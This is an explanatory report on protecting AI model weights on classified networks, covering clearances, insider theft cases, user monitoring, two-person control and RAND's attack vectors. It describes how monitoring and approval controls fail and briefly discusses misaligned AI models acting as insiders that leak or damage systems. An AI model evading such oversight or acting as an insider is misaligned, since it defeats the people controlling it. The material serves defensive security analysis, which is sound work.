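For contractors, the full Top Secret clearance process takes 243 days on average, according to DCSA figures that the trade publication ClearanceJobs reported in 2026. That includes 20 days to start the case, 97 for the investigation and 126 for adjudication. Official figures vary a lot depending on what they count.

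| What the figure covers | Period | Cases counted | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole process, contractors | Mid-2026 | All | 243 days | 197 days |
| Whole process, contractors | October to December 2025 | Fastest 90% | 227 days | 156 days |
| Whole process, all agencies | January to March 2026 | Fastest 90% | 148 days | 85 days |
| DCSA's investigation only | April to June 2026 | All | 82 days | 57 days |

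The contractor figures for late 2025 come from ClearanceJobs (2026). The last two rows come from the council, which groups Top Secret with other high-risk cases and Secret with other moderate-risk ones. Its goal for the whole process is 75 days for high-risk cases and 40 for moderate-risk ones. The high-risk figure fell from 205 days to 148 in one quarter, so the process seems to be getting faster, but the switch to counting every case makes the newest figures look worse than the older ones.

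The data also have gaps. A 2023 inspector general's review, cited by GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that several of the seven intelligence organisations it covered did not accurately record how long clearances took. The size of the backlog is also uncertain, since the council's main report gives 121,000 pending DCSA investigations in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, while its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) gives more than 152,000 for the same quarter.

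DCSA hopes that AI will speed up background checks. *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes an official who in June 2026 described using AI to make "little tiny decisions" and pass them up to a person. Individual checks may now take hours instead of months, but the average Top Secret investigation for a contractor still takes more than three months.

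Many people start work before the final decision. According to the council's incomplete data, about 80% can begin after a preliminary determination, which is based on a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The engineer could probably do unclassified work in the meantime, but would normally have to wait for compartmented access.

### The 13 guidelines

Adjudicators apply Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4), which has been in force since 2017. It sets out 13 kinds of concern, lettered A to M. When it adopted the directive, the Energy Department found no substantive differences from the previous guidelines.

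| Guideline | What might raise a concern |
|---|---|
| A. Allegiance to the United States | Supporting a group that wants to overthrow the government by force |
| B. Foreign influence | Relatives, friends or property abroad that a foreign service could exploit |
| C. Foreign preference | Acting for another country's benefit, or hiding a foreign passport |
| D. Sexual behaviour | Crimes, or conduct that exposes the person to blackmail |
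| E. Personal conduct | Lying on the questionnaire |
| F. Financial considerations | Unpaid debts or unexplained wealth |
| G. Alcohol consumption | Drink-driving, or arriving drunk at work |
| H. Drug involvement and substance misuse | Illegal drugs, including cannabis, or misused prescriptions |
| I. Psychological conditions | A condition that a qualified professional thinks impairs judgement or reliability |
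| J. Criminal conduct | An offence, even without a conviction |
| K. Handling protected information | Taking confidential files from a former employer |
| L. Outside activities | Paid work for a foreign government or company |
| M. Use of information technology | Breaking into a system or bypassing its controls |

Each guideline also lists facts that reduce the concern, such as the passage of time or a debt the person is now repaying. Seeing a counsellor does not by itself count against an applicant. The adjudicator weighs the person's whole record but must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security.

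The engineer's parents fall under Guideline B. The adjudicator considers which country they live in, whether they have ties to its government, and how strong her ties to the United States are. Parents who are retired teachers in India will probably not stop her from getting a clearance, but a brother who works in a Chinese military laboratory might. If the decision goes against her, she receives a statement of reasons and can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge.

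### Compartments and the polygraph

A clearance alone doesn't admit an administrator to any compartment. Under the need-to-know rule, the agency in charge of each compartment must also agree that her job requires access. She then signs a non-disclosure agreement and attends a briefing on the compartment's rules. She may need admission to every compartment whose data appears in readable form on her servers, so she may end up with broader access than any of the analysts she supports.

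Some agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, also require a polygraph, which records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions. A counterintelligence polygraph covers espionage, sabotage, leaks and secret foreign contacts, and a fuller version also covers serious crime and drug use.

The polygraph is a poor way to find spies when few employees are spies. The National Research Council illustrated this in 2003 with a hypothetical group of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. If examiners set a fairly accurate test to catch eight of the ten, it would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. If they set it to flag only about 40 innocent people, eight spies would pass. Apart from detecting lies, the test may deter some people from applying or prompt others to confess because they fear it.

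### Administrator rights

An engineer who has the necessary clearance and compartment access still needs separate approval for an administrator's account. Her manager has to justify the request, a security officer confirms her clearance, and whoever is responsible for the system approves the specific rights. She should use the administrator's account only for administrative work and an ordinary account for everything else. Her rights should be narrow, so that someone who restarts model servers can't also erase the logs.

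A Defense Department checklist copied on STIG Viewer (2020) lists Tier 3 investigations, used for Secret clearances, and Tier 5 investigations, used for Top Secret, as the most relevant for people with privileged access. The government is merging its five tiers into three, but agencies have until the end of fiscal year 2027 to switch. The engineer already has a Tier 5 investigation for JWICS, so she faces little further background scrutiny for her administrator rights.

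Under the Pentagon's Manual 8140.03, cyber staff need a foundational qualification for their role, such as a degree, a training course or a commercial certificate, and must then show that they can do the work on the job. The department now defines 79 such roles and is making AI training compulsory for all of them, according to *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training* (Vincent, 2026). Mark Gorak, a senior official, told the FedTalks conference that he wants to test candidates on a cyber range instead of relying on their credentials. He also said the department was short of 24,000 people in a cyber workforce of about 240,000, which must tempt managers to give existing staff more access rights.

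### After the clearance

Under SEAD 3, the engineer needs approval for private foreign travel and must report arrests, serious debts, suspicious approaches, and close, continuing relationships with foreign nationals. At her level she must also declare foreign bank accounts and property, a new spouse or flatmate, and any unusual gain of $10,000 or more. She is also supposed to report certain warning signs in colleagues, such as unexplained wealth. An AI researcher with friends and former colleagues in a dozen countries will have far more to report than most contractors.

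The government used to reinvestigate people with a Top Secret clearance only every five or six years. Continuous vetting replaces this with automated checks of criminal, financial, travel and other records. If police arrest the engineer in another state, an alert should reach DCSA, whose staff confirm that it concerns her and decide whether to investigate. DCSA stopped offering periodic reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

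By then agencies had enrolled 78% of the people the reform is meant to cover. The rest don't handle classified information. Some hold positions of public trust, and others hold low-risk jobs, for which enrolment is due to begin in the summer of 2027. The national security workforce is already enrolled, but only at stage 1.5 of the programme. The council does not expect to reach the full version, 2.0, until fiscal year 2028, and it rates its own progress on managing risk as "poor".

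Part of the delay comes from the computer system that is supposed to run this vetting. The Pentagon planned to finish it in 2019 and now expects to do so in 2027 or fiscal year 2028, according to testimony in EIN Presswire's *Hearing Wrap Up*. Staff also have to deal with the alerts, and the number needing further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in one quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. Contractors told DCSA that they had no reliable timetable for a decision and that some people with unresolved alerts were still working in trusted positions, according to ClearanceJobs. An early warning is much less useful if an administrator keeps full access for months before it is reviewed.

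Vetting checks detect only what leaves a record. An administrator who befriends a foreign intelligence officer and is paid in cash may not trigger an alert, so agencies also have to monitor what administrators do at work.

### Who may build a model and who may run it

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. A foreigner with rare expertise can sometimes get limited access to information up to the Secret level, but never to Top Secret. Naturalised and dual citizens are eligible, though their foreign ties get closer attention.

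Companies building commercial models don't have to limit the work to cleared citizens. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied researchers who wrote leading AI papers and found that about 38% of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degrees in China, slightly more than in the United States. The count includes universities as well as companies, and where people studied doesn't establish their current citizenship. Even so, a rule limiting AI development to cleared citizens would probably exclude many of the people who do it now.

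A Chinese citizen who works at the developer may have written part of the training code, and may even have access to the weights, but can't enter the room where the government runs the same model. This restriction helps protect classified data, which exists only on the government's side. It does much less to protect the weights or the model's integrity, because someone could copy or poison the model at the developer before any cleared person handles it.

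The division between cleared and uncleared staff also makes repairs harder. If the model starts misreading a certain kind of report, the researcher who understands the fault best may not be allowed to see an example. A cleared engineer then has to reproduce the problem with unclassified text, and if she can't, she may have to solve it alone. Developers can help by keeping a cleared team to fine-tune and support the government's version, but that team will be smaller than the one that built the original model.

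### American escorts for engineers in China

Microsoft faced a similar shortage of eligible staff when it began selling cloud services to the Pentagon, and handled it badly. In July 2025 the investigative newsroom ProPublica disclosed that engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department systems for nearly a decade, supervised by American "digital escorts." The systems were at Impact Levels 4 and 5, which hold sensitive but unclassified data, including material that directly supports military operations. The disclosure did not concern IL6 or Top Secret systems.

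DISA's citizenship rule barred the engineers from working on these systems directly, so Microsoft had them describe each repair to an escort in the United States over a video call and send the commands for it. The escort pasted the commands into the government's system.

The escorts had clearances but often lacked the skill to understand what they were pasting. One contractor advertised the job at $18 an hour, with a Secret clearance as the main requirement and technical skills as merely desirable. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the scheme, told ProPublica that an escort would have no idea if a script called "fix_servers.sh" did something malicious. A current escort thought a malicious change would eventually be discovered, but perhaps only after it had done damage.

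Microsoft replied that its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that the escorts received training. A former vice-president said audit logs were a further safeguard. ProPublica found no proof that any of the engineers had attacked the government. Microsoft also said it had told the government about the escorts, but ProPublica later reported that the security plan Microsoft submitted in 2025 did not mention China or foreign engineers.

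Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work that July. In September the Pentagon limited work on its clouds to "personnel from non-adversarial countries" and required escorts to be technically qualified in the work they supervise, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). Cloud companies must also log the names of the escort and the engineer, the engineer's country of origin, and the commands they ran. The rule still allows supervised engineers from other foreign countries, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that no foreign engineer should ever have access.

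Congress put the ban into law in December 2025, but accounts of its scope differ. ProPublica describes a ban on people based in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, while GovWin's *Cloud Computing Provisions in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes one on those countries' citizens, wherever they live and whoever supervises them. On GovWin's reading, a Chinese citizen with a US green card could no longer administer a Level 5 cloud, though DISA's older rule allowed this. The ban also covers indirect access. An earlier proposal by Stefanik, *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–8* (2025), counted knowledge of a system's configuration, network layout and security controls as indirect access. A definition that broad could affect an engineer who sees only an error report.

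Hegseth ordered an investigation and an outside audit in 2025, but the Pentagon did not answer ProPublica's questions about their progress. The rule and the law cover only the Pentagon. Microsoft has used similar escorts on a cloud for civilian agencies, including part of the Justice Department.

An air gap stops an engineer in China from joining a call with someone at a JWICS terminal. But the same weakness can return if an uncleared specialist at the AI developer writes a repair script and a cleared technician carries it across the gap and runs it without understanding it. The technician's clearance is reason to think she won't knowingly run a malicious script, but to recognise one she needs the technical knowledge that the escorts lacked.

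### Private vetting for custodians of weights

The developer's own copy of the weights is easier to steal than the copy on a classified network, and the people who guard it usually have no government clearance. In their draft standard for AI developers, Thiergart and colleagues propose a private equivalent of clearance. The company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from level one for ordinary office staff to level five for custodians of the weights.

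Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the government's form. At the top two levels, the company would also interview candidates and their referees. It would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and monitor them between screenings. Staff would have to report foreign contacts from the third level up and give notice of travel from the fourth. Custodians would also accept restrictions on what they do after leaving.

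Only custodians could enter the protected rooms without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them a custodian, would have to approve operations on the weights. Suppose a company has 20 custodians, each with a 1% chance of secretly working for a foreign service. The chance that at least one does is about 18%, but the chance that at least two do is only 1.7%. With five custodians, the chance of at least two falls to 0.1%. The real risk would be higher, because a service that has recruited one custodian can use that person to find another. The second person also has to understand what the first is doing, or the arrangement is no safer than having a digital escort supervise an engineer.

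Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is good enough against the most capable states. A company can use only the records it may lawfully obtain, such as bankruptcy filings, and can't ask an intelligence agency whether anyone has seen the candidate with a foreign intelligence officer. US law also bars most private employers from using polygraphs. In their draft, they suggest that companies may need the government's help, through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers, and leave open whether anything less would be adequate.

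### Developed Vetting in Britain

Britain's nearest equivalent to a Top Secret clearance is Developed Vetting (DV), for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. An employer has to sponsor the applicant, as in the United States. United Kingdom Security Vetting, a government body, checks criminal, financial and security service records, and a vetting officer interviews the applicant at length about family, relationships, money, drink, drugs and political views. Officials normally expect applicants to have lived in Britain for about ten years, and some posts are open only to British nationals.

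| | US Top Secret clearance | Custodian under the private draft | UK Developed Vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government adjudicators | The company | Government |
| Records available | Government and commercial | Those a company may lawfully obtain | Government and commercial |
| Later checks | Continuous automated checks | Every 13 months, with monitoring | Usually a full review after seven years, with yearly appraisals |
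| Polygraph | At some agencies | Illegal for most private employers | Not part of the standard process |

British vetting relies more on interviews and on managers who know the person, while American vetting increasingly relies on data. A manager may notice resentment that doesn't show up in an administrator's records, but may miss a concealed arrest that an automated check could catch.

### Delay, privacy and origin

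Long waits for clearances also create security risks. In September 2026, about 250 prospective hires at CISA, the government's civilian cyber defence agency, were still waiting for clearances, according to *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A classified AI system with too few administrators may get its patches late, or one person may end up doing jobs that should be separate. For contractors, adjudication now takes longer than the investigation that produces the evidence. If much of that time is spent in a queue, the government could shorten it without learning less about the applicant.

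The benefits of vetting are harder to measure because nobody can count the spies it deters. In a GAO survey, as described by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians, 45% of contractors reported that the latest reforms had not changed their ability to manage risk when taking on staff. The survey measured opinions about bringing in new staff, so it doesn't show that continuous vetting fails to catch people already inside.

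Vetting also creates files that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. According to ProPublica, a breach about a decade ago, attributed to Chinese state hackers, exposed personal information on more than 22 million people, most of them applicants for clearances. The clearance forms list debts, relatives abroad and past mistakes, which could help a foreign service choose whom to approach. If AI companies adopt their own version of the form, each will hold similar files on the few people who can access its model weights, probably with weaker protection than the government's.

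The hardest question in vetting is how to treat national origin. Executive Order 12968 forbids discrimination by national origin in granting access to classified information, but Guideline B allows an adjudicator to count relatives in a hostile country against an applicant. The concern is real, because a government can threaten family members within its reach, but the burden falls mostly on immigrants and their children. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage, in 2022 after critics said it cast suspicion on researchers of Chinese descent.

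AI companies have less freedom than the government to choose staff by citizenship or national origin. An employer may reserve a job for citizens when a law or government contract requires it, but a developer that kept Chinese-born Americans off its research teams as a precaution would risk a discrimination claim. It would also lose skilled people, and a foreign intelligence service could still recruit its American-born staff. Strict citizenship and vetting rules seem justified for the small group who can read classified data or copy the weights on a government network. For the much larger group who build the models, it would be better to limit what any one person can copy or change, regardless of birthplace.

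## What do past insider cases show about catching a trusted administrator?

No public case involves an administrator who copied a model's weights from a classified network, so the best evidence comes from insiders who took other material. Edward Snowden, Joshua Schulte, Jack Teixeira and Nathan Laatsch all did technical work for US defence or intelligence agencies and held Top Secret clearances, so each had passed the kind of vetting that a model's administrator goes through. A fifth insider, Linwei Ding, worked at Google on the machines that train and run its AI.

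### Five thefts and how they came to light

| Person | Role and access | What he took | How it came to light | Which control failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edward Snowden | Contract systems administrator, later an analyst, at an NSA site in Hawaii | About 1.5 million documents, by a disputed congressional estimate | He left for Hong Kong, and newspapers published some of them in June 2013 | Limits on administrators' access, and monitoring at his site |
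| Joshua Schulte | CIA software developer with administrator rights on a closed network | The agency's hacking tools, in 2016 | WikiLeaks began publishing them in March 2017 | Monitoring, and control of passwords and drives |
| Jack Teixeira | Network technician in an Air National Guard intelligence unit | Intelligence reports, many about the war in Ukraine | Newspapers reported in April 2023 that they were circulating online | Supervisors' duty to report warning signs |
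| Nathan Laatsch | IT specialist in the Defense Intelligence Agency's Insider Threat Division | Notes from Secret and Top Secret reports, in 2025 | The FBI received a tip | No internal check is publicly known to have caught his offer to a foreign government |
| Linwei Ding | Google software engineer | More than 1,000 files on AI chips and data centres, from 2022 | Google noticed a later upload, then learned about his Chinese company | Limits on who could open the files, and follow-up of the alarm |

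Of these cases, Schulte's theft most resembles a theft of model weights. A CIA task force concluded in 2017 that the agency had lost at least 180 gigabytes of data and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, the size of 17 copies of a 2-terabyte model. The network had no user activity monitoring and kept poor records of server activity, which helps explain the wide range. Staff shared administrator passwords, and there were no effective controls on removable drives. The task force admitted that if a foreign state had taken the data and kept quiet, the CIA might still not have known. In 2024, a judge sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the theft and for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

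Snowden gave his documents to journalists to expose surveillance programmes, and a federal appeals court later ruled that one of these, the bulk collection of phone records, was illegal. Prosecutors charged him in 2013, but he has lived in Russia since then and has never stood trial. Officials told journalists in October 2013 that the NSA had not yet installed its newer monitoring software at his site in Hawaii because the network there lacked the capacity.

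The Air Force inspector general reported in 2023 that Teixeira's supervisors had caught him taking notes on intelligence he didn't need for his job and told him to stop, but he continued. Some of them kept the full details from security officials because they feared an overreaction. The inspector general thought a proper report could have shortened the leak by several months. At night, members of the unit could be alone for hours, and nobody had to approve what they printed. Teixeira pleaded guilty in 2024 and was sentenced to 15 years in prison.

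According to Anderson (2025), in *Spy-catcher saw “stupid” tech errors others made*, Laatsch's job involved "enabling user monitoring on individuals with access to DIA systems", including colleagues under secret investigation. He also had access to tightly restricted projects called special access programmes, according to JNS's *Former US defense intelligence staffer pleads guilty*. In March 2025 the FBI learned that he had offered classified information to a friendly foreign government, and an agent posing as that government's representative began writing to him. Laatsch copied reports into a notepad at his desk and later left a thumb drive of typed documents in a park, according to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Government Employee Arrested for Attempting to Provide Classified Information*.

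Nextgov's *Intelligence agency employee pleads guilty to trying to share classified info* (2025) reports that a camera near Laatsch's desk recorded the copying. But the FBI was already investigating him by then, so the video supplied evidence against a known suspect. He pleaded guilty in August 2026, and his sentencing is scheduled for 27 January 2027, according to Gokmen's *Ex-US government official pleads guilty to sharing classified info* (2026).

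Prosecutors said Ding uploaded confidential files to his personal cloud account from May 2022 to May 2023, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The stolen trade secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer, not model weights. According to prosecutors cited in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he did not tell Google about his ties to two Chinese companies, and an intern used his badge while he was in China to make it look as if he was in the office.

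Google did detect a further upload in December 2023. According to the original indictment, Ding told an investigator that he had wanted a record of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted the files. His plausible explanation was apparently enough to close the matter for several weeks. Google searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese AI company.

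A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He was sentenced to one year less a day for stealing the trade secrets and is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Someone who copied a commercial model's weights might face similar charges, unless the weights were classified.

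The organisation's own monitoring did not stop the main theft in any of the five cases. This is limited evidence against monitoring. Snowden's site and Schulte's network lacked monitoring tools, so their cases mostly show what happens without them. Cases that monitoring catches early are also less likely to become public, because an agency can quietly dismiss someone who tried to copy a few files. But outsiders or colleagues supplied the decisive information so often that an agency should make concerns easy to report and act on them quickly.

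### An unproven case at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives met government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). Prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at the company, with intercepting oral communications. OpenAI fired him and said it had seen no sign that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data.

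Prosecutors alleged in October that Alfozan had frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who encouraged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. They later alleged that dozens of recordings on his computer came from OpenAI meetings. He denies stealing trade secrets for Saudi Arabia, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*.

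Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November to the single charge, which carries up to five years in prison, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* reports that prosecutors then told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. At a hearing on 24 November they said his computer held trade-secret material, which does not by itself prove theft. The judge said "there is no spy story that we are talking about right now" and ordered his release on a $1 million bond. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though his lawyers plan to seek a delay.

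The case can't show how an insider behaves until a court has decided what Alfozan did. But the discovery of the recorder is a good reason to search meeting rooms as well as network logs, whoever planted it.

### What agencies have had to do since 2011

President Obama signed Executive Order 13587 in October 2011, after Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst, had given hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks. The order requires every agency that operates or uses classified networks to run an insider threat programme. Minimum standards issued in 2012 require each agency to put a senior official in charge, train staff to recognise and report warning signs, and monitor activity on classified networks. A central team must be able to combine records from security, personnel and computer departments, because one odd login means little until someone connects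 it with other evidence, such as an undeclared foreign trip. Contractors with clearances have had to run similar programmes since 2016.

All four cleared men took their documents after the order came into force, so the government had already identified the problem. Agencies failed mostly by not carrying out their own rules thoroughly.

User activity monitoring records what a named person does on a classified network. Under national policy, agencies must be able to capture keystrokes, screens, the content of emails and chats, and copies of the files a person handles. For a model's administrator, this would show the commands she typed and any file she exported. Administrators are harder to monitor than analysts because their normal work can look like theft. An analyst who copies two terabytes at night is clearly doing something strange, but an administrator may be making a backup, so the monitoring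 team needs a list of approved maintenance to compare with the administrator's activity.

Least privilege means giving each account only the access its owner's job requires. Teixeira had to maintain a network that carried intelligence, but he didn't need to read the reports on it. At Ding's trial, the defence argued that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google employees and contractors, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury rejected this defence, but the claim, if accurate, suggests that Google's access rules were too loose.

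Agencies find it hard to take away access. The Pentagon's inspector general found in 2016, three years after Snowden's disclosures, that the NSA had not meaningfully reduced the number of people with privileged access or finished installing software to monitor them. Each privilege usually has a reason, and a manager who removes one risks delaying urgent repairs. Giving administrators rights that expire when a task ends helps, because nobody has to remember to withdraw them.

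Prosecutors said that Schulte deleted log files after copying the CIA's tools, which he could do because his rights on the network included its logs. An administrator can't edit or delete log entries in this way if her server sends a copy of each one, as it happens, to a machine that only another team controls. That team also needs an alert if the entries stop arriving, since the cause may be a fault or a deliberate interruption.

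Dual authorisation means the system refuses a command until two people approve it. NIST's catalogue of controls includes it for sensitive commands and for deleting logs or backups, but NIST's standard starting lists leave it out, even for systems rated high. A classified system may therefore have it only if other rules or the system's owner add it.

### One spy among 10,000 staff

Suppose an agency has 10,000 staff, one of whom is a spy, and its monitoring software flags 99% of spies and 1% of everyone else. The software will almost certainly flag the spy, but it will also flag about 100 innocent people, so the chance that any flagged person is the spy is only about 1%.

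This is the base-rate problem, which also makes polygraphs a poor way to find spies. When very few people are guilty, even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. If each alarm took two days to investigate, the 101 files would take one investigator about 200 working days, or roughly a year. If the software produced a list that long every month, the agency would need about eleven investigators to keep up, and most months they would find nobody. After enough false alarms, the investigators might well accept an explanation like Ding's.

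Real software is unlikely to be so accurate. If it wrongly flagged 5% of innocent staff, the list would contain about 500 of them. To produce only one false alarm per spy, it would have to wrongly flag just one innocent person in 10,000.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. An equally accurate one would then clear 99 of the 100 innocent people the first test flagged, leaving one innocent person and the spy under suspicion. But the mistakes often overlap. For example, both tests may flag an innocent technician for working nights and moving large files.

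An agency can do better by watching fewer people more closely. If only 20 people can reach a model's weights, a check that wrongly flags 1% of innocent people produces, on average, one false alarm every five rounds. The main benefit is that investigators can look into each alarm properly. An alarm is also more likely to be real, but only because a foreign service has more reason to recruit these 20 people than a random employee.

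The agency can also base alarms on specific actions instead of general warning signs. Many loyal employees have debts or complain about their managers, but hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to copy a terabyte to a removable drive outside a planned transfer. Such an alarm would have few false positives, but it would be much less useful against someone like Laatsch, who took notes on a few reports by hand.

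### What a second person adds

Monitoring has to identify the disloyal person, usually after they have done something. Two-person control applies to everyone and blocks an action until a colleague agrees, so nobody needs to know who is disloyal. US nuclear weapons rules use this approach, requiring at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step.

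If one employee in 10,000 is a spy and two people are chosen at random, the chance that both are spies is one in 100 million. That figure assumes the two are independent, which colleagues rarely are. If a spy could persuade or recruit a particular colleague one time in 100, the chance of a corrupt pair would be about one in 500,000. That is 200 times higher, but still far below the one-in-10,000 risk of trusting a single person.

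An inattentive approver is probably a bigger weakness than one who conspires with the administrator. If an approver reads half of the requests carefully and recognises four out of five malicious ones among them, she will stop only 40% of malicious requests, though an administrator who expects her to read any given request may never try. Approving dozens of routine actions a day will make her less attentive, so agencies should require a second person's approval only for the few actions that could do serious harm. The approver also has to understand what she is approving, which Microsoft's digital escorts often didn't.

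A two-person rule can also fail because of how the organisation works. If the two share passwords, as staff did on Schulte's network, one person can supply both approvals. If both report to a manager who wants the job done quickly, the approver may not feel free to refuse. An intruder who controls the software that records approvals may not need either person. The agency can reduce these risks by choosing the second person from another team with a different manager, giving each person their own smart card, and running the approval system on machines that neither administers.

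Shortly after Snowden's disclosures, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for its system administrators. In a 2016 review, the inspector general found that the agency still didn't consistently lock the racks holding its most sensitive servers. Unlocked racks undermine a two-person rule for commands, because someone who can reach the disks alone can get around it.

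### Which actions on a model need two people

The engineer who runs models on JWICS may carry out hundreds of actions a week. Most, such as restarting a program or checking how busy the chips are, don't need a second person. The table lists the actions that should require one, though no published rule sets out this division for AI systems.

| Area | Actions that should need two people | Who the second person should be |
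|---|---|---|
| Weights | Copying them off the server, decrypting a backup, installing a new version | Someone outside the team that runs the servers |
| Logs | Deleting entries, keeping them for less time, switching off monitoring | A member of the security team that holds the logs |
| Fine-tuning | Adding documents to the training set, releasing the tuned model to users | Someone responsible for the documents' compartment |
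| Access rules | Creating an administrator's account, widening anyone's access, changing the model's standing instructions | A security officer or the owner of the data |

A two-person rule should cover installing model weights as well as copying them, because an administrator who could install a version alone could replace the tested model with an altered one. Both people should approve the hash of the exact file, and the server should refuse any other, so that no one can swap the file after approval. Changes to a training set should require the same two-person approval, because one extra document might carry a secret from the wrong compartment or poison the model.

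Changes to access rules need the most care because a single change can undo all the other protections. An administrator who can create a second account for herself can use it to approve her own requests. If the site uses confidential computing, the two-person rule should also apply to approving software and releasing keys.

One person should usually be able to reduce access alone. If an engineer sees files leaving the network at night, she should be able to cut the connection or suspend an account without waiting for a colleague, because a short outage is easier to repair than the theft of a model's weights. She could misuse that power to shut down a model that commanders rely on, so the system should alert another team whenever she uses it. During a military operation, the agency may decide that an outage is the greater risk and require a second person for a full shutdown.

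Emergencies will sometimes also require an action from the table when only one qualified person is available. Many organisations allow for this with an override that immediately notifies a security team. The agency should review each use within a day or so and count how often it happens, because a site where staff use the override every week doesn't really have two-person control.

The main difficulty is staffing. A site that wants two qualified administrators on duty around the clock has 336 hours to fill each week, which takes about ten people working 35 hours each. Many sites won't have that many, but they could schedule sensitive actions for the daytime or have an approver at another site review requests on her own terminal. A remote approver can check a command and a file's hash, but she can't see whether someone is opening the server cabinet, so physical work still needs two people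 in the room.

### AI agents with authorised access

*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agencies treat AI models as potential insiders when they have access to classified information, networks and staff. A model with such access could leak or damage something by mistake, or because its training gave it goals that its operators didn't intend, and existing insider threat rules mostly refer to "a person". Pistillo and colleagues recommend testing models under hostile conditions that resemble their actual use, monitoring them continuously, and limiting the harm they could do if both measures failed. They acknowledge that bad behaviour in such tests doesn't necessarily mean a model will behave that way in service. Least privilege, activity logs and human approval suit models much better than vetting does, because they limit what an account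 can do whoever or whatever is using it. Much of an insider threat programme depends on facts about people, but a model has no debts or relatives abroad to investigate, and prison doesn't deter it. One set of weights can also run as thousands of copies with the same faults, so two copies approving each other's actions would not amount to two-person control.

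## Would today's protections stop a top-priority state operation?

Today's protections would probably not stop a top-priority state operation from stealing a model's weights. Vetting, monitoring and two-person rules make theft from a classified network much harder, but a leading state that assigned 1,000 people and up to $1 billion to the job could target the staff, the suppliers and the building at the same time. It could also try to steal the developer's copy instead, which is probably easier. That route would not yield classified documents, because the developer doesn't have them.

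### RAND's five levels

Each level on RAND's scale of defences, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a level on its scale of attackers. A system at SL1 should withstand amateurs, and one at SL2 should withstand a professional hacker looking for easy targets. SL3 should hold against major criminal groups and insiders, SL4 against the routine operations of leading state services, and SL5 against the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. The measures range from off-the-shelf products at SL1 to isolated networks at SL5 (RAND, 2024). Some of the measures needed for SL5 were not yet feasible when the study appeared.

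RAND listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways to get at a model's weights. It included a method if there was evidence of its use in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for uses that had not been made public. The experts then estimated how likely each category of attacker was to succeed with each method. For example, they gave an amateur less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, and the most capable state more than 80%.

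Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* reproduces the list in nine groups. No public study scores a classified network against the list, so the last column here is a rough judgement of how a well-run network would do.

| Group | Example | What a classified network changes |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a flaw the supplier doesn't know about | Outsiders struggle to reach the flaw, but slow patching helps anyone already inside |
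| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff into revealing a password | A password is of little use without a smart card and a terminal |
| Undermining access control | Planting a backdoor in a security product | Little, if the agency buys the same product |
| Bypassing the main defences | Finding a less secure copy | Nothing, for copies held elsewhere |
| AI-specific attacks | Distilling the model from its answers | Outsiders can't send it questions |
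| Reaching isolated data | Crossing an air gap, or tapping a line | Encryption, shielding and media control all help |
| Physical access | Breaking in, or planting a device | Guards and alarms make this much riskier |
| Supply chain | Altering equipment before delivery | Inspection helps, but can miss a well-hidden change |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion or placing a candidate | Vetting and monitoring help, though not reliably |

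Isolation helps most against cheap attacks that can be launched from anywhere. The remaining attacks are slow, expensive and risky, which rules out most criminals but not a state that has made one model its priority.

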